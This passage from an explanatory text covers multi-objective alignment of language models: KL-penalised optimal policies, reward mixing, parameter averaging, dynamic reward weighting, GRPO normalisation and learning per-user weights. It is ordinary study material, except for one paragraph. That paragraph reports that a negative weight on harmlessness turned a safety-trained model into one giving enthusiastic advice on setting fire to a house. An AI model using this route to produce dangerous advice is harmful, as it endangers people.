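MOCI requires the user to set the number of types in advance. Shah and colleagues warn that setting too few merges different behaviours into one distorted reward function, and setting too many splits a single behaviour into redundant groups. They suggest replacing the fixed number with a Dirichlet process, a statistical model that can add types as the data require.

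## Value weights in language models

A language model is also a policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Reward models trained on people's judgements can score each answer on values such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Training a model too hard to maximise a learned reward can make it worse, so developers usually also penalise it for moving away from a reference model, typically a copy from before this stage of training. With this penalty, the model's behaviour changes gradually as the weights change, whereas the delivery robot's behaviour stays the same and then changes abruptly.

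### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ and $\mathbf r(y)$ its list of rewards, one per value. Training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the reference model. It is zero if the two give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

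$$\pi_{\mathbf w}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r(y)/\beta}}{Z_{\mathbf w}},$$

where $Z_{\mathbf w}$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r(y)$ and substituting the result turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z_{\mathbf w}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathbf w}).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi=\pi_{\mathbf w}$. So $\pi_{\mathbf w}$ is the unique optimal policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves this in the same way.

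Dividing the probabilities of two answers removes $Z_{\mathbf w}$:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathbf w}(y)}{\pi_{\mathbf w}(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\;e^{\mathbf w\cdot(\mathbf r(y)-\mathbf r(y'))/\beta}.$$

Two weight vectors therefore give the same policy only if switching from one to the other changes the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. That amount can vary between prompts.

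Suppose a prompt has two answers, scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reference model gives them equal probability, and $\beta=0.5$. A weight of 0.6 on the first value gives the first answer a probability of 0.60, and a weight of 0.8 gives it 0.77. Without the penalty, either weight would select the first answer every time.

The weights can matter even when the values don't conflict. B beats F by 1 unit on safety and 5 on speed, so it scores higher at every weight. A delivery robot that chooses only between these two, with a penalty strength of 1 and a reference policy that picks them equally often, therefore follows F 27% of the time when only safety counts and 0.7% when only speed counts. If the robot chooses between E and F instead, the weights make no difference, because E leads by 2 units on both values.

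As the penalty weakens, the robot's equivalence regions effectively return. The table shows how often the robot follows B if it can choose among all six policies and its reference policy picks each equally often.

| Penalty strength | Weight on speed 0.45 | Weight on speed 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 73% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The first row matches the partly random robots from the discussion of demonstrations, because the formula is the same.

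With two values, raising the weight on the first by a small amount, and lowering the other to match, changes the expected difference between the two rewards at a rate of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_1-r_2)}{\beta}.$$

The variance is over the model's own answers and is never negative, so raising a value's weight never shifts the trade-off against that value. The trade-off shifts most on prompts where the model's likely answers differ widely in how they balance the two values.

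Errors in the weights are no longer harmless over a wide range, but small errors lower the objective only slightly. By the formula above, a model trained with weights $\mathbf w'$ falls short of the best objective for $\mathbf w$ by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathbf w'}\|\pi_{\mathbf w})$. In the two-answer example, if the true weight is 0.8, training with 0.6 lowers the objective by 0.036, and training with 0.75 lowers it by 0.002. For small errors, the shortfall is roughly proportional to the square of the error.

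### Taking the likeliest answer

Software can also make a model always give its most likely answer instead of drawing one at random. In the two-answer example, all weights above 0.5, including 0.6 and 0.8, then produce identical behaviour.

The reference model still matters. The likeliest answer is the one that maximises

$$\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

so the reference model's habits act like an extra value that no one's weight vector mentions. If the reference model gave the first answer a probability of 25%, the switching point would move from 0.5 to about 0.77, and weights of 0.6 and 0.8 would select different answers. In practice, most systems choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the likeliest token at each step need not lead to the likeliest complete answer.

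### Mixing rewards, conditioning on weights and averaging parameters

The most direct way to use weights is to train a model on the weighted sum of the rewards. Researchers often call this MORLHF, for multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback. It targets $\pi_{\mathbf w}$ directly, but every new weight vector requires another training run.

Giving the value weights to the model as an input avoids training a separate model for each weight vector. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an early method, inserts the weights into small matrices that fine-tuning adds to each layer of the network. In a test with helpfulness and harmlessness, this single model found a better front than eleven models trained separately, each with a different weight vector. Each of those models had only one weighted sum to maximise, so they must have stopped short of their optima or stayed closer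 to the reference model.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent method of this kind, MOC, to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card. MOC puts the weights at the start of the prompt. Other recent methods set the weights automatically. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) adapts them to the prompt, and *Meta-Aligner* (2026) optimises them together with the policy. These methods may suit a user whose priorities vary with the task, but the weights no longer simply reflect what the user asked for.

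Averaging parameters requires only one trained model per value. "Rewarded soups", a method from 2023, multiplies each model's parameters by the weight on its value and adds the results. This takes almost no computation, but the averaged model may be far from $\pi_{\mathbf w}$. Suppose a network has one parameter $\theta$, and the log-odds of the first answer in the example are $\theta^3$. The best models for each value alone have $\theta=1.26$ and $\theta=-1.26$. Averaging them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the first answer a probability of 0.61, while $\pi_{\mathbf w}$ gives it 0.77.

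Combining the models' probabilities avoids this problem. If $\pi_i$ is the best penalised policy for value $i$ alone and the weights sum to 1, then

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta},$$

which is $\pi_{\mathbf w}$ again. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply this rule to each token as the models write. They also prove that averaging parameters can miss the optimum under the usual KL penalty. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, their method scored 12.8% higher overall than averaging, but mixing rewards still did better when they balanced harmlessness against humour. Their method also has to run all the models at once.

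The rule also works with negative weights, which the weighted value systems discussed so far exclude. With a negative weight on harmlessness, a model trained to be harmless can be used to make responses more harmful. When Shi and colleagues gave harmlessness a weight of −4 and helpfulness a weight of 5, the harmlessness score was −14.88, compared with −8.26 when all the weight was on helpfulness, and the model gave enthusiastic advice on setting fire to a house.

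More recent methods are designed to need little compute, as averaging does. *Bone Soups* (2025) trains each model on a combination of rewards, then averages the models. In a small example where the best parameters are (2, −0.6), averaging models trained on single rewards gives (2, 0), while Bone Soups gives about (2, −0.58). *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead learns directions in parameter space for helpfulness and verbosity and mixes them.

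### Changing the weights during training

Reward mixing normally keeps the same weights throughout a training run. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed weights miss the non-convex parts of the Pareto front. They also argue that a model may learn one objective quickly while training continues to focus on it. They therefore adjust the weights during training.

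Their main method starts with equal weights and raises the weight of any objective whose gradient agrees strongly with the sum of all the gradients:

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\eta}{\mu}\,\nabla J_i\cdot\sum_k\nabla J_k\Big).$$

Here $J_i$ is performance on objective $i$, and the constants $\eta$ and $\mu$ control how fast the weights change. The algorithm then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Lu, Wang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and rewarded accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The table shows the results with GRPO, a common training algorithm.

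| Weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity | Accuracy | Answer length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| 1/3 each | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted during training | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

The adjusted weights gave shorter and clearer answers than any of the fixed weights, without losing accuracy. The best policy for a set of positive weights is always Pareto-optimal, so if another policy dominates the result of training, training didn't find the best policy for those weights. This reasoning isn't conclusive here, because the numbers are averages over several saved versions of each model, evaluated on test problems. Still, the fixed-weight runs look unfinished, since the run with the highest weight on conciseness gave slightly longer answers than the run with the lowest. The comparison therefore doesn't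 show that the fixed weights missed a non-convex part of the front.

Mixing fills any dents in the front, as it did with the robot's randomised policies. Zhong and colleagues prove that weighted sums recover the whole front if the model can represent every distribution over answers. The penalty doesn't change this, since a mixture's KL divergence from the reference model is never greater than the average of the two models' divergences. Lu, Wang and colleagues emphasise that the mapping from a network's parameters to its outcomes is non-convex. That can trap training in a poor solution, but it dents the front only if the network can't represent the mixtures. Even then, a company could send half of its prompts to one model and half to another and get the average of their outcomes.

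Dynamic weighting is better understood as a way to train faster and further. On average, it reached the front about six training steps sooner, out of roughly 70. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, because the model quickly learned to write short answers. The final weights therefore reflect what was hard to learn more than they reflect anyone's values. The method also leaves out the KL penalty, so the closed form doesn't describe its result. With two other models, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and dynamic weighting brought only limited gains.

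Lu, Wang and colleagues have another method for users who specify their own weights. It multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is higher if the last update increased the hypervolume. This factor can change the size of the learning step but not the relative weights. In standard GRPO, it should not change the step size either, because GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, which cancels any common factor.

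### Weights that shift by accident

Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide how many rewards an answer earned. Suppose a model writes two answers, there are two yes-or-no rewards, and the first answer earns neither. GRPO gives the answers normalised scores of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, so a second answer that earns both gets 1.41.

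*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding the rewards first makes answers with the same total indistinguishable, and describes this as a loss of information about trade-offs. But if someone's values really are a weighted sum, nothing is lost, because two answers with the same total are equally good to them.

Separate normalisation also changes what the weights mean. If helpfulness scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 and harmlessness scores have one of 0.1, equal weights make a unit of harmlessness count five times as much as a unit of helpfulness. This ratio may differ for the next prompt. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls separate normalisation an implicit form of reward weighting and proposes training separate policies. *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the weighted total and changes only the number that GRPO divides it by, which preserves the relative weights within each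 prompt.

Newer methods still adjust weights on purpose. *SAW* (2026) sets them according to the stage of training, after finding that, with equal weights, one model's reward for correctness levelled off early while its reward for format kept changing. In the mathematics experiments of Lu, Wang and colleagues, however, accuracy needed more training than the other objectives, so no single schedule suits every task.

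### How closely scores follow the requested weights

He and colleagues measured whether a model's outcomes come in the same order as the requested weights. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. They compared MOC with reward mixing, rewarded soups and RiC, an earlier method that puts target rewards in the prompt. They tested each method on eleven weight vectors, except reward mixing, which they tested on five.

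| Method | Tau: humour and helpfulness | Tau: harmlessness and helpfulness | Average hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.2 |
| Reward mixing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.9 |
| Rewarded soups | 1.00 | 0.96 | 7.5 |
| RiC | 0.78 | 0.91 | 8.0 |

He and colleagues describe MOC as significantly more controllable than all the other methods, but its tau is no higher than that of reward mixing. The variance formula predicts a perfect order for exact optimisers under a KL penalty. Tau also doesn't measure how far the outcomes move. With rewarded soups, humour and helpfulness were in perfect order, but the outcomes were on average about 30% closer together than with MOC. MOC's clearer advantage is its larger hypervolume. Reward models produced all the scores, so the test doesn't show whether people would notice the differences.

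MOC also uses the weights partly as targets. Training raises the weighted reward, but it also pulls the model's average rewards towards the weights themselves, so a weight of 0.8 on humour pushes the humour score towards 0.8. A model that hits these targets may not be the best one for a person who values humour at 0.8 and helpfulness at 0.2.

He and colleagues also trained an agent to fish or gather wood by maximising a plain weighted sum. One objective dominated the results at most weights. This is expected, because a weighted sum without a penalty selects corners of the front, but they count it as a failure to follow the weights.

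People usually use words rather than numerical weights to tell a language model what to change. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) found that models given such requests also changed qualities they weren't asked to change. For example, a request to make a text harder to read could also affect its formality. Larger models were better at judging how far to go, but their overall error did not improve. The tests included OpenAI's o1 and o3, and later models may do better. Numerical weights have the same problem if the rewards are entangled, because raising one reward can also raise another that the user didn't want.

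### Weights for individual users

Few people could say how much weight they give to humour, so some systems learn people's weights from their choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which models each user's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards that all users share. PReF learns the base rewards from comparisons by many identified users, then keeps them fixed and uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a new user's weights from their answers to 10 to 20 questions. It then steers the language model towards the user's reward without retraining the model. In a test with real people, the personalised answers won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default answers.

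The base rewards need not correspond to named values. Shenfeld and colleagues note that one can transform the base rewards with any invertible matrix and adjust the weights to compensate, which leaves every prediction unchanged. For the delivery robot, the algorithm might learn "speed plus safety" and "speed minus safety" as its base rewards. A customer with weights of 0.45 on speed and 0.55 on safety would then have weights of 0.5 and −0.05. The second weight is negative even though the customer values both speed and safety. Such weights can predict choices well, but no one can infer a user's values from them unless the base rewards have a known meaning.

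The base rewards also depend on who supplied the data. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) finds that the learner needs users with different weights to learn the shared dimensions. If all the robot's customers valued speed and safety equally, their choices would reveal only the sum of the two, and the system could not serve a later customer who cared mostly about safety.

When a user has given only a few answers, their estimated weights depend heavily on the starting point. PReF pulls a new user's weights towards zero, and in the closed form, weights of zero give back the reference model. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) instead uses earlier users to learn a common starting point that can be adapted with limited feedback. A person with unusual priorities may therefore need to give more answers than most before the system serves them well.

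PReF selects the pair of answers whose score difference is most uncertain, so its questions are chosen to estimate the weights rather than the behaviour they produce. Such questions may not change what the delivery robot does, but the extra precision is more useful for a language model that samples its answers, since nearly any change in the weights changes its probabilities. The benefit shrinks quickly as the error falls. In the two-answer example, reducing the error from 0.2 to 0.05 gives a benefit of 0.034, and removing the remaining error adds only 0.002.
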